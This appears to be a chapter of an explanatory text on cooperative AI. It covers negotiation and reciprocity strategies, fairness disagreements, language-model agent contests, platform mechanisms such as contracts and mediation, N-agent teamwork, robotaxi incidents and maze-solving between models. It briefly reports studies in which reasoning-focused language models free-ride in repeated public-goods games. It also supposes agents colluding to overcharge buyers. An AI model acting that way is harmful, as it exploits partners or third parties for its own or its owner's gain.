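Game theorists have found deeper versions of this problem. Albrecht and colleagues cite results showing that, in certain games, players who hold beliefs about one another's behaviour can't all predict correctly and also play optimally given their predictions. No list of types can solve this in those games. In simpler cases like the two robots, one side can solve the problem by randomising a little or by not adapting for a while.

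The sign of this problem is that the system's beliefs swing back and forth, and the partner changes its behaviour each time the system has changed its own. A developer can confirm this by having the system keep its behaviour fixed for several rounds. If the first robot stays on the left, the second moves left and they match from then on. If the partner keeps changing even while the system's behaviour is fixed, the changes have some other cause, and a shorter memory is the better remedy.

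## Cooperating when goals differ

Most of the training and adaptation methods described so far assume that everyone receives the same payoff, but partners often have interests of their own. Suppose a purchasing agent can pay up to £100 for a part that costs its supplier £60 to make. Any price in between leaves both better off, but every extra pound for one side comes from the other. Researchers call this a *mixed-motive interaction*, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

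The purchasing agent has to discover that a deal is possible, although it doesn't know the supplier's costs, and then agree on one of many workable prices. It also has to avoid being exploited, for instance by a supplier that takes the money and ships faulty parts.

### Reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a system plays 100 rounds of the first section's prisoner's dilemma with the same partner (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner). It could always cooperate, defect in every round after the partner's first defection (grim trigger), play tit-for-tat, or play a more forgiving tit-for-tat that ignores a random third of the partner's defections.

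The table shows how these strategies do with a selfish partner that always defects, a reciprocator that plays tit-for-tat, and a reciprocator that defects by mistake 5% of the time when it would otherwise cooperate. Each cell gives the system's average total, then the partner's.

| System's strategy | Selfish partner | Reciprocator | Reciprocator that errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperation** | 0, 300 | 200, 200 | 190, 205 |
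| **Permanent retaliation** | 99, 102 | 200, 200 | 120, 120 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 99, 102 | 200, 200 | 134, 137 |
| **Forgiving tit-for-tat** | 66, 168 | 200, 200 | 182, 196 |

All the strategies do equally well with the partner that reciprocates, because neither side ever defects. With the partner that errs, permanent retaliation ends cooperation at the first slip, which comes after about 20 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat does only slightly better. After a slip, the system retaliates just as the partner returns to cooperating, so the two take turns defecting until another slip leaves both defecting permanently. Forgiveness breaks this cycle, but it reduces the system's earnings by a third with the partner that always defects.

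A selfish partner that plans ahead would still defect against unconditional cooperation, but it may cooperate with a system that retaliates. Against permanent retaliation, defecting gains it 1 immediately and loses it 1 in every later round, so cooperating is in its interest if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. Against the forgiving version, one defection gains 1 and loses an average of 4/3 in the next round, so that chance must be at least 75%. If the system forgave more than half of all defections, the partner would gain by defecting however long the interaction lasted. A system that expects only a few more meetings therefore can't be very forgiving without giving such a partner a reason to defect.

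The system can also become less forgiving as evidence accumulates. If the system cooperates for three rounds, a cooperative partner that defects by mistake 5% of the time will defect in all three only once in 8,000 interactions.

### An algorithm that negotiates

Tit-for-tat is designed for one kind of game. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across the 144 possible structures of two-player, two-action games, where a structure is defined by the order in which each player ranks the outcomes. The study used six measures of performance and games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Generalised tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in other games, and algorithms that minimise regret did poorly. Only one algorithm, S++, ranked near the top on every measure at every game length.

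S++ calculates a set of strategies from the game's payoffs, then chooses among them. The version that played with people had 13. Five propose different compromises, some fair and some favouring one side, and punish a partner that departs from them. Five more follow the same compromises without punishing. The others include one that guarantees the security value and one that learns a best response.

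The algorithm also keeps an *aspiration*, which is the payoff per round it currently thinks it can get. It considers only strategies that could earn that much, follows one for m rounds, and then updates its aspiration:

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over those m rounds

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λᵐ is 0.9 and the algorithm starts out hoping to earn 3 per round in the prisoner's dilemma by exploiting its partner. If the partner defects too, it earns 1 per round and its aspiration drops to 2.8. After seven such periods, it falls below 2, and mutual cooperation becomes acceptable. In Chicken, two copies of S++ similarly begin by trying to bully each other and then settle on a fair compromise.

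The algorithm punishes a partner that defects until the partner has earned less than it would have by keeping to the compromise. In the prisoner's dilemma, one round of retaliation only cancels the gain from defecting, because the partner earns 3 for the defection and 1 during the punishment, the same total as 2 in each round for cooperating. A second round makes the defection a loss, and the algorithm then stops retaliating.

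S++ cooperated with copies of itself but not reliably with people. Across four games, it and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not consistently do better. Crandall and colleagues therefore added *cheap talk*, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs, and called the result S#.

Before each round, both players can choose messages from a fixed list. S# uses them to propose a compromise, threaten to punish the partner for breaking it, praise the partner or announce forgiveness. If the partner's proposal could meet S#'s aspiration, S# considers only strategies that fit the proposal, but it does this less often with a partner that doesn't follow its own proposals.

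In the final study, 66 people played three games with one another and with S#, without being told whether their partner was a person or S#. Cheap talk doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Pairs of S# cooperated more often than either of these pairings, and even without messages they cooperated about as often as people who could send them to each other. S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established and usually did what it said it would. Many people abandoned cooperation and broke their word, and those who abandoned cooperation almost always earned less as a result.

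The results cover five two-player games in which both sides knew all the payoffs, whereas a purchasing agent doesn't know its supplier's costs. Conversation also seems essential for cooperating with people, since *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with them when it can't talk.

The S# study also hid who was a machine. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people knew when their partner was a machine, and they met a new partner in each of ten rounds. They cooperated about as often with fair language-model agents as with other people, but less often with agents that were selfish or that always cooperated. Unconditional cooperation therefore isn't a reliable way to get people to cooperate.

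### Disagreement about what is fair

Two systems can both be willing to cooperate and still fail because they disagree about fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show this with a game that could represent two companies' agents choosing a schedule for a shared loading dock:

| | Agent 2 picks morning | Agent 2 picks evening |
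|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks morning** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks evening** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria. An agent that maximises the total payoff picks morning, which gives 5 instead of 4. An agent that maximises the lower payoff picks evening, which gives 2 instead of 1. A third standard is to maximise the product of the two average payoffs. Under this standard, both parties follow the same coin toss, which gives them averages of 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5 instead of 4.

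If agent 1 maximises the total and agent 2 protects the worse-off party, they pick different schedules and get nothing. The same happens if they swap standards, even though each then picks the schedule it likes less. If the morning schedule gave agents 1 and 2 payoffs of 3 and 2, and the evening schedule gave them 2 and 3, a fair coin toss that both could see would satisfy every impartial standard.

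Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately with two methods that produce cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and agents from different training runs usually cooperated in that game. They did somewhat worse in the schedule game when they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed. In a more complex game of collecting coins on a grid, some agents also mistook a different standard for defection and punished it.

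The proposed remedy is a *norm-adaptive* policy, which gives an agent a list of standards it can follow. If its partner's behaviour fits another standard on the list, the agent picks from the list again, at random or with a preference for some standards. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the coin game, one pairing with different standards scored 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the best possible result. When one agent could use either standard, the score was 0.69. In the schedule game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

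However, a flexible agent can be exploited. If agent 2 accepts either schedule and agent 1 accepts only morning, agent 2 gets 1 per round instead of 2. Agent 2's designer might therefore want it to insist on evening, but if agent 1's designer reasons the same way about morning, both agents get nothing.

Better communication alone can't remove this trade-off. Suppose each agent's policy is part of an equilibrium built around its preferred schedule. Agent 1 can't earn more than 2 against agent 2's policy, which supports the evening schedule. If it could, it would gain by abandoning that schedule, and the schedule wouldn't be an equilibrium. For the same reason, agent 2 can't earn more than 1 against agent 1's policy. Either schedule would therefore be better for one agent than the at most 2 and 1 they get with these policies, and no worse for the other.

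These experiments also gave each agent full knowledge of the other's payoffs and a short list of standards. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents that can discuss which principles to use. For now, a designer who can talk to the other company should probably agree on a standard with them before deployment. Agreeing on a standard requires much less than sharing code, and a requirement like "alternate between morning and evening" is easy to check.

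### Language-model agents among strangers

Negotiations between companies rarely come with a payoff table. The Concordia contest tests language-model agents in situations described in words. It follows Melting Pot, an earlier contest for reinforcement-learning agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2024 Concordia contest, in which 25 teams submitted final agents.

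The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played a series of social dilemmas on a reality show. Another language model, acting as game master, decided what happened after each action. Every team had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the program around it, such as the agent's memory and the questions the agent asked itself.

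The organisers kept the 14 final scenarios secret. In some, an agent was a *visitor* among a majority of unfamiliar characters, which tested whether it could learn how they did things. In others, copies of the agent were the *resident* majority, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when a few outsiders joined. Some of the unfamiliar characters were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and others cooperated only if their partners did.

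The average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five agents were clearly better than a simple baseline agent. A requirement for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered a scenario's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The ranking also changed with the choice of partners. When the five best agents and the baseline then played one another, the agent that had ranked first with the organisers' characters came last, below the baseline, and the one that had ranked fourth won. A company that chooses an agent by its performance with one set of partners could easily choose the wrong agent for another set.

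Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had fitted the agents to those scenarios. The model also sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer. These low scores are therefore weak evidence about what more capable models would do.

### When better reasoning reduces cooperation

More capable models may understand negotiations better without cooperating more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that shows why. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, both receive it. Otherwise, both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty.

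If both players name $5, each earns $5. A player who thinks one step ahead names $4 instead and earns $6. A player who expects the other to name $4 names $3, and so on. Two players who follow this reasoning to its end both name $2 and earn $2.

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites two similar findings from 2025. Li and Shirado found that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated public-goods games, where everyone benefits from contributions but each player saves by not contributing.

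Reasoning doesn't seem to be the only cause. In the 2026 experiments, recent models nearly always defected in single-round dilemmas, with reasoning on or off. Defecting earns the most in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so this doesn't show that a model can't cooperate. Free-riding in a repeated game is more worrying because other players can respond in later rounds, and everyone may end up worse off.

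### Selecting agents for specific properties

Choosing agents with certain properties can make cooperation more likely when goals differ. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a section of an online curriculum, presents a proposal to break cooperativeness into narrower properties that developers can specify, test and train. These include whether an agent keeps commitments when doing so leaves it worse off, whether it can recognise a group's norms, and how easily others can exploit it.

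The argument for this approach is that a high cooperation rate in a familiar game can be misleading. A model may have read about the prisoner's dilemma, may recognise that it is being tested, or may cooperate only because it doesn't understand that defecting would benefit it more. Testing one property in many different tasks makes such explanations easier to rule out. Researchers then have to show separately that the property improves outcomes between agents.

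The S# study offers some evidence of this second kind. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if the people had kept their promises and stayed loyal once cooperation began. Developers can test both behaviors. For example, the developer of a purchasing agent could record how often it keeps its promises, particularly when it later receives a better offer.

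But whether most of these properties are good depends on the agent's other properties. For example, an agent that keeps its word is a better partner if it makes fair offers, but more dangerous if it makes threats. Persuasion distinguished the best agents in the Concordia contest from the baseline, but a persuasive agent can talk its partner into a bad deal.

Owners may not want the most cooperative agent either. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that most people and companies would probably choose an assistant that protects their interests over one that always puts the common good first. Selecting agents that reliably keep agreements seems more realistic, because this also benefits the owner. But developers can only do this for agents they control, so it wouldn't change the supplier's agent.

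### Building cooperation into the platform

A platform's operator can instead change the interaction so that cooperating is in each agent's own interest. Tewolde and colleagues compare repeated meetings, reputation, mediation and contracts as ways to do this.

A *contract* changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents agree that whoever defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 1.5. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, an agent earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, it earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

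A *mediator* acts for agents that choose to delegate to it. If both agents in a pair delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that agent. An agent that delegates earns 2 when its partner also delegates, instead of the 1 it would earn by defecting. When its partner doesn't delegate, it earns the same as it would by defecting, so delegating never leaves it worse off.

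*Reputation* lets new partners see an agent's record. A record that shows only the agent's own actions can be misleading, because a defection may have been justified punishment. The record can also include the earlier partners' histories, but agents then have more to interpret.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Whether agents reach such an outcome is a separate question. They tested six language models in four social dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the result of universal defection and 1 that of universal cooperation:

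| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 |
| **Reputation, with partners' histories** | 0.23 |
| **Reputation, own record only** | 0.32 |
| **Repeated meetings** | 0.59 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 |

The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The score fell to 0.02 without any mechanism, but rose to at least 0.99 with repeated meetings, mediation or contracts. So under these three mechanisms, the models that cooperated also earned the most.

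Tewolde cautions that the test compares particular versions of each mechanism, so a different design could change the ranking. For example, the agents could vote on a contract or mediator, but they had no way to agree on how to interpret a bad reputation.

Contracts and mediation also require more from the platform than a reputation record does. Someone has to observe what each agent did and enforce the payment. This is easy when the contract specifies a delivery date and much harder when it depends on the quality of advice. An online marketplace could hold a supplier's payment until the parts pass inspection. Two vehicles at a junction have no time to negotiate a contract, but a city could provide a mediator by installing traffic lights.

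A developer who can choose the platform should probably start with contracts where the platform can verify actions, and use mediation where both sides trust the same intermediary. Reciprocity is still necessary with either approach, because agents can exploit whatever the contract leaves out.

### When to refuse

A system should refuse a deal that is worse than its alternative. If the purchasing agent can buy the same part elsewhere for £80, it should turn down an offer of £85, even though it could pay up to £100.

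Refusing an unfair deal is harder to justify, because both sides lose while they disagree. In the schedule game, agent 2 can accept the morning schedule and earn 1 per round, or hold out for the evening schedule, which would earn it 2 per round. With 20 rounds left, accepting earns 20. Holding out earns more only if agent 1 gives in after fewer than 10 rounds of disagreement. The system therefore needs evidence that its partner is likely to give in, and a limit on how long it will wait.

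A system should stop cooperating with a partner that keeps exploiting it but be willing to resume, because what looks like exploitation may be an error or a different standard of fairness. It can say what it objects to, withhold cooperation long enough to make exploitation unprofitable, and then offer to cooperate again. If the partner exploits several of these offers, the system should make fewer or leave. A malicious partner won't respond to these incentives, so the system should leave if it can rather than retaliate.

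A system should sometimes refuse an agreement that benefits both parties because it would harm others. For example, two suppliers' agents could agree to charge £95 for a part that each would otherwise sell for £70. This would leave no cooperation gap between the agents, but every buyer would pay £25 more. The gap accounts only for the system and its partner, so a developer has to specify separately which agreements the system must reject.

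## Controlling several agents among outsiders

The hypothetical requirement for a vehicle fleet covers junctions where only one vehicle belongs to the fleet. As the fleet grows, two or three of its vehicles will often meet at a junction, along with human drivers and other companies' vehicles. A policy that works well for one vehicle can fail when several use it at once.

Suppose two fleet vehicles whose paths cross are waiting at a junction, and a driver flashes her headlights to let somebody through. Each vehicle has learned that drivers like her flash to mean "go ahead", and either would be right to go if it were alone, but they both go and block each other. Besides interpreting the driver's signal, the vehicles need a way to decide which of them goes. Better inference about the driver wouldn't help, because both vehicles have already read her correctly.

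### N-agent ad hoc teamwork

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies teams of M agents in which the designer controls N and outsiders fill the other M − N places. The designer doesn't choose N, which can change from one task to the next. For example, if lifting a box takes three warehouse robots, a company may supply one of them today and two tomorrow. The aim is to maximize the average team score over all the teams that might form. The problem reduces to ordinary ad hoc teamwork when N = 1, and to ordinary cooperative training when N = M, since there are then no outsiders.

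A small game shows why a designer can't simply copy a good single agent. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. Each outsider chooses 1 a third of the time.

If the designer controls one agent, its policy makes no difference. If it always chooses 0, the team wins when exactly one of the two outsiders chooses 1, which has a probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it always chooses 1, the team wins when both outsiders choose 0, and the probability is again 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Training could therefore settle on either policy or on any mixture of them. The differences appear when the designer controls two agents:

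| How the two controlled agents choose | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| **Both always choose 1** | 0 |
| **Both always choose 0** | 1/3 |
| **Each independently chooses 1 a third of the time** | 4/9 |
| **One always chooses 1, the other always 0** | 2/3 |

Two copies that choose independently can't have more than a 4/9 chance of winning. In an experiment with this game, copies of a policy that had been trained as the only controlled agent won about 30% of rounds, while agents trained together won about 65%.

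But the best policy for the team can be bad for the outsider. If 1 means entering a junction and 0 means waiting, the outsider never gets through in the last row, because a fleet vehicle enters every time. In the third row, it gets through in 4/27 of rounds, or about 15%. The fleet's requirement prevents this by limiting delays for other drivers as well as for its own vehicles.

### Training the agents together

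Wang and colleagues' learning method, *policy optimization with agent modelling* (POAM), gives each controlled agent's policy a latent summary of its teammates, like the summaries described earlier. The network that produces this summary learns by predicting what every teammate observes and does. All controlled agents share one policy, but each also receives its own identification number so that they can take different roles.

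A third network, the *critic*, estimates how much more the team will score. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to a better result than the critic estimated. The critic learns from the experience of all the agents, including the outsiders, but the policy learns only from that of the controlled agents. After training, each controlled agent needs only its own observations.

The 2024 experiments used five tasks. One was a chase in which at least two of three predators must catch the prey together, and the other four were battles from the video game StarCraft II. The outsiders came from teams trained by five standard algorithms. POAM had the highest final score in three tasks. In the other two, a version without the summaries did about as well as POAM after enough training. Both versions did worse with outsiders from new training runs.

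When a policy was trained as the only controlled agent, copies of it generally did worse as they filled more places on a team. In the largest battle, the copies averaged 15.9 out of 20 in mixed teams but 12.2 in a team made up entirely of copies. Part of this drop may come from losing the skilled outsiders, who scored about 19 or 20 in their own teams. But the policy had also never trained with another copy of itself.

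Later methods have improved on POAM. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses one central network that receives the observations of all the controlled agents and chooses their actions one at a time. Each choice can depend on the earlier ones, so in the three-agent game the network could choose 1 for the first agent and then 0 for the second. In one StarCraft battle, it performed better than a centralised version of POAM alongside each of the five kinds of outsider, and it needed less than half as much training. However, the agents need a reliable link to the central network, which is easier to provide in a warehouse than on the road.

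*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the critic the outsiders' histories during training. In the paper's example, two controlled agents and four outsiders win a round only if all six choose the same number. Each outsider chooses 0 with 90% probability in half of the games and 25% probability in the other half. If the controlled agents choose 0 and win, they may have chosen well or simply met outsiders who usually choose 0. A critic that has seen the outsiders' earlier choices can separate these explanations better, which reduces the variance of the training signal from 0.221 to 0.124.

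In a grid version of Stag Hunt, agents trained this way did better with all four kinds of outsider, although one of the differences could be due to chance. In a StarCraft battle, the improvement was clear for POAM but not for the central network. The extra information can also make the signal noisier for actions the policy rarely takes. Still, using it seems a sensible default when the outsiders are simulated, because their histories are then available and the finished policy doesn't need them.

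The outsiders in these experiments follow fixed policies, so the experiments can't show how easily an outsider could learn to work with the controlled agents.

### Internal and external coordination

A fleet can coordinate perfectly with itself and still be hard for outsiders to understand. Suppose two fleet vehicles and a driver play the three-agent game repeatedly. The fleet leaves a third of the rounds to the driver, who tries to learn when to enter. If the order is always first vehicle, second vehicle, driver, she can learn it after a few rounds, and every round after that succeeds.

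Now suppose the vehicles draw lots by radio before each round to decide whose turn it is. They still never clash with each other, but the driver can't tell which rounds are hers. If she always enters, only a third of rounds succeed. If she always waits, two-thirds succeed, but she never gets through. A developer who checks only for clashes within the fleet can't distinguish the two arrangements.

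The 2024 experiments hint at this problem. In the StarCraft battle of five units against six, one algorithm's teams scored highest on their own (18.8 out of 20) but had the lowest average when mixed with the other algorithms' teams (9.8). The margin was small, and the pattern didn't hold in every battle.

*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two kinds of coordination. It writes the team's value as a sum over every possible group of members, where each group's term is the value that group adds beyond the smaller groups within it. The terms for groups with only controlled agents make up *internal cooperation*, and the terms for groups with at least one outsider make up *external teamwork*.

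For example, two fleet robots might work with one outsider, where each robot can move 1 load per hour alone. The fleet robots move 4 together, so their pairing adds 2. Either of them moves 3 with the outsider, so each of those pairings adds 1. If all three move 7 together, the full group adds nothing beyond what the individuals and pairs contribute. Internal cooperation is then 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, from the fleet robots and their pairing, and external teamwork is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, from the outsider and its two pairings. A software update that raised internal cooperation by 1 and lowered external teamwork by 2 would increase the fleet's output in the company's own tests from 4 to 5 loads per hour, but reduce the mixed team's from 7 to 6.

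The framework uses this decomposition to decide how much credit each agent gets during training, and the 2026 paper reports that this improves POAM. The derivation matches larger groups with rewards counted over more time steps. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, assumed a similar matching. The matching seems more like a convenient choice than a fact about teams, so the experimental results are a better reason to try the method than the theory is.

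### Teams whose members come and go

The N-agent experiments draw a team at the start of each task and keep it until the end, whereas vehicles at a junction continually arrive and leave. Yuan and colleagues point out that many methods for ad hoc teamwork also assume that the number and type of teammates stay constant during a task.

Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, drop this assumption for a single learner. In their *open* teams, teammates can enter or leave without notice. *Graph-based policy learning* treats the current members as points in a network, with links between them, and repeats four steps:

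1. Infer each teammate's type from its behaviour so far.
2. Predict how likely each teammate is to take each action.
3. Estimate the value of every combination of actions by adding one term for each agent and one for each pair.
4. Average over the teammates' likely actions, and take the action with the highest average value.

In symbols, the third step is

Q(a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ is agent i's action, Qᵢ is its individual term, and Qᵢⱼ is the term for agents i and j.

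Suppose a robot can carry a light box alone, which is worth 1, or go to a heavy box, which is worth 3 if another robot goes there too. It expects one teammate to go to the heavy box with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.2. The robot values the heavy box at 3 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.7, so it goes there. If the first teammate leaves, that teammate's terms disappear, the value drops to 0.6, and the robot takes the light box. It needs no retraining, because the same networks produce the terms for however many teammates there are.

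Using pairs also saves a lot of computation. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 combinations of actions, but only 275 individual and pairwise values. But pairs can't represent every task exactly. If all three robots go to the heavy box, the values of the three pairs add up to 9, although the box is worth only 3.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) reports that the method scored significantly higher in open teams than standard single-agent and multiagent learning. These results are for tasks where the learner can see everything, and the original work assumes that each teammate follows a fixed policy. The method also controls only one agent, whereas a vehicle fleet needs to coordinate several while the outsiders around them keep changing.

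### Fleets in mixed traffic

Automated vehicles can sometimes help human drivers without any new convention. Dense traffic often develops stop-and-go waves, in which drivers repeatedly brake and accelerate. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes a field experiment with human drivers and one automated vehicle on a circular track. The researchers told the drivers to behave as if they were in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves. The researchers switched on the automated control only after unsteady traffic had lasted at least 45 seconds.

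According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave soon disappeared, then came back when a person took over the vehicle again, which is good evidence that the automated control made the difference. The other drivers only had to keep following the car ahead. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) later found that a single vehicle in one of four lanes also reduced swings in speed on a motorway near Nashville.

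A vehicle has a harder task when it must recognise what people want it to do. Police in California sometimes create a *traffic break* by switching on their lights and weaving slowly across all lanes of a freeway. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this gives crews time to remove debris or clear an accident. He was confused when he first encountered a traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

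On 5 November 2026, three Waymo vehicles drove into a construction zone. The next day, one of the company's driverless taxis tried to get past police vehicles conducting a traffic break in San Francisco. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless vehicles from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The department told CBS News that the November incidents came after the company had taken corrective action over similar ones in May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

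The three vehicles in the construction zone illustrate a risk that is greater for fleets. Human drivers also misread closures, but because they differ in experience and attention, they are less likely than vehicles running the same software to make the same mistake in the same place.

Agents under the same control can also overload a service they share, even when each one makes a reasonable choice. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat dark signals as four-way stops, as drivers are supposed to, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

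An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive 5, no vehicle waits long. If an outage raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. A test with one vehicle would not reveal this problem. Waymo responded by giving its vehicles more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

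Remote staff can also give the wrong answer. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), states that the assistant answered "No" and the vehicle drove past. Five other cars also passed the bus illegally, so a vehicle that copied the drivers around it would have made the same mistake.

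## Language-model agents from different developers

Most of the agents described so far have to infer a partner's convention from its actions. An agent built on a language model can ask an agent from another developer what its convention is, or describe its own plan in English and propose a convention, before either of them acts. In the A/B game, a single message saying "I'll play A every round" would be enough.

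Language models also have much more in common with one another than the Hanabi agents that invented private codes during training, because they learned from much of the same human writing. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that teams of Grok 3 Mini agents averaged 14.9 points in Hanabi and teams of o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini agent among o4-mini agents scored between those averages. This evidence is preliminary, but the mixed teams' scores did not collapse as they did when Hu and colleagues paired separately trained agents.

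But an agent can misread a sentence just as it can misread a hint, and the mistake may be harder to notice when both sides recognise every word.

### A maze split between two agents

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested how well 32 language models solve mazes in pairs without a fixed protocol. Each maze is a 6 by 6 grid in which 30% of the cells are walls, and the shortest route usually takes seven to nine steps. Each agent gets a copy with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents have to agree on every move and reach the goal within 50 turns. The instructions don't specify how to name a cell or who should propose the moves. Both agents have the same objective, so their failures can't be explained by the conflicts of interest that cause problems for language models in social dilemmas.

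The researchers also gave the mazes to single agents, first with every cell visible and then as two half-hidden copies. This separates the ability to solve mazes and combine maps from the ability to work with somebody else. Another model read each dialogue, extracted the agreed route, and scored it as

(a − b)/a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

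Working alone, about half the models solved nearly all the fully visible mazes, and about a third of the models did significantly worse when given two half-hidden copies of the same maze. Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than it had alone. Davidson and colleagues call this drop the *collaboration gap*. The cooperation gap instead compares a system with the other agents its partner could have met. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini reached the goal in only 1% of mazes, although that model can solve such mazes alone. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tended to show the largest drops. GPT-5 showed hardly any drop, as two copies of it solved 97% of the mazes and the remaining failures were grading errors.

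### How two agents misread the same coordinates

In one failed dialogue between two Grok 3 agents, the first wrote each cell as (row, column) without saying so, and the second wrote it as (column, row). The agents appeared to agree because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same cells in both systems.

The trouble began when the two agents read (1,2) as different cells. The first agent took it to mean the cell to the right of the start, which its map showed as open, while the second took it to mean the cell below the start, which its own map showed as a wall. Both maps were right. The first agent made things worse by reporting (2,1) as open too, although its map didn't show that cell.

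Only a cell with two different numbers could reveal the mismatch. If the first agent had written "(1,2) is the cell to the right of the start", the second could have corrected its reading immediately. The swerving robots have the same problem with left and right, except that here one sentence can solve it. Both agents ran on the same model, so having the same developer doesn't guarantee a shared convention.

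Psychologists use the term *grounding* for making sure that both sides understand something the same way. When OpenAI's o3 opened a dialogue, it specified a coordinate system, confirmed the starting cell, asked for the missing information and proposed the next steps. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but did not specify a coordinate system.

Davidson and colleagues rated how thoroughly 53 pairings grounded their dialogues, and these ratings correlated strongly with the pairings' scores (0.69). Agents that planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.47 for those that worked out their moves as they went. Planning ahead didn't seem to help if the pair hadn't first shared its maps. These correlations don't prove that grounding caused the better scores, because stronger models might be better at both. The researchers tried to account for model strength, but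 they had to assign the strength ratings themselves. They also told the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged grounding.

### Who speaks first

When the two models differ, the result often depends on which one starts the dialogue. The table shows the share of mazes solved. The "stronger" model is the one that does better when each is paired with a copy of itself.

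| Stronger model | Weaker model | Two copies of the stronger | Two copies of the weaker | Mixed pair, stronger opens | Mixed pair, weaker opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | GPT-5 nano | 97% | 5% | 65% | 51% |
| **o3** | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 1% | 52% | 31% |
| **Grok 3 Mini** | GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 1% | 63% | 18% |
| **Grok 3** | GPT-4.1 mini | 13% | 1% | 26% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | GPT-4.1 | 67% | 23% | 36% | 54% |

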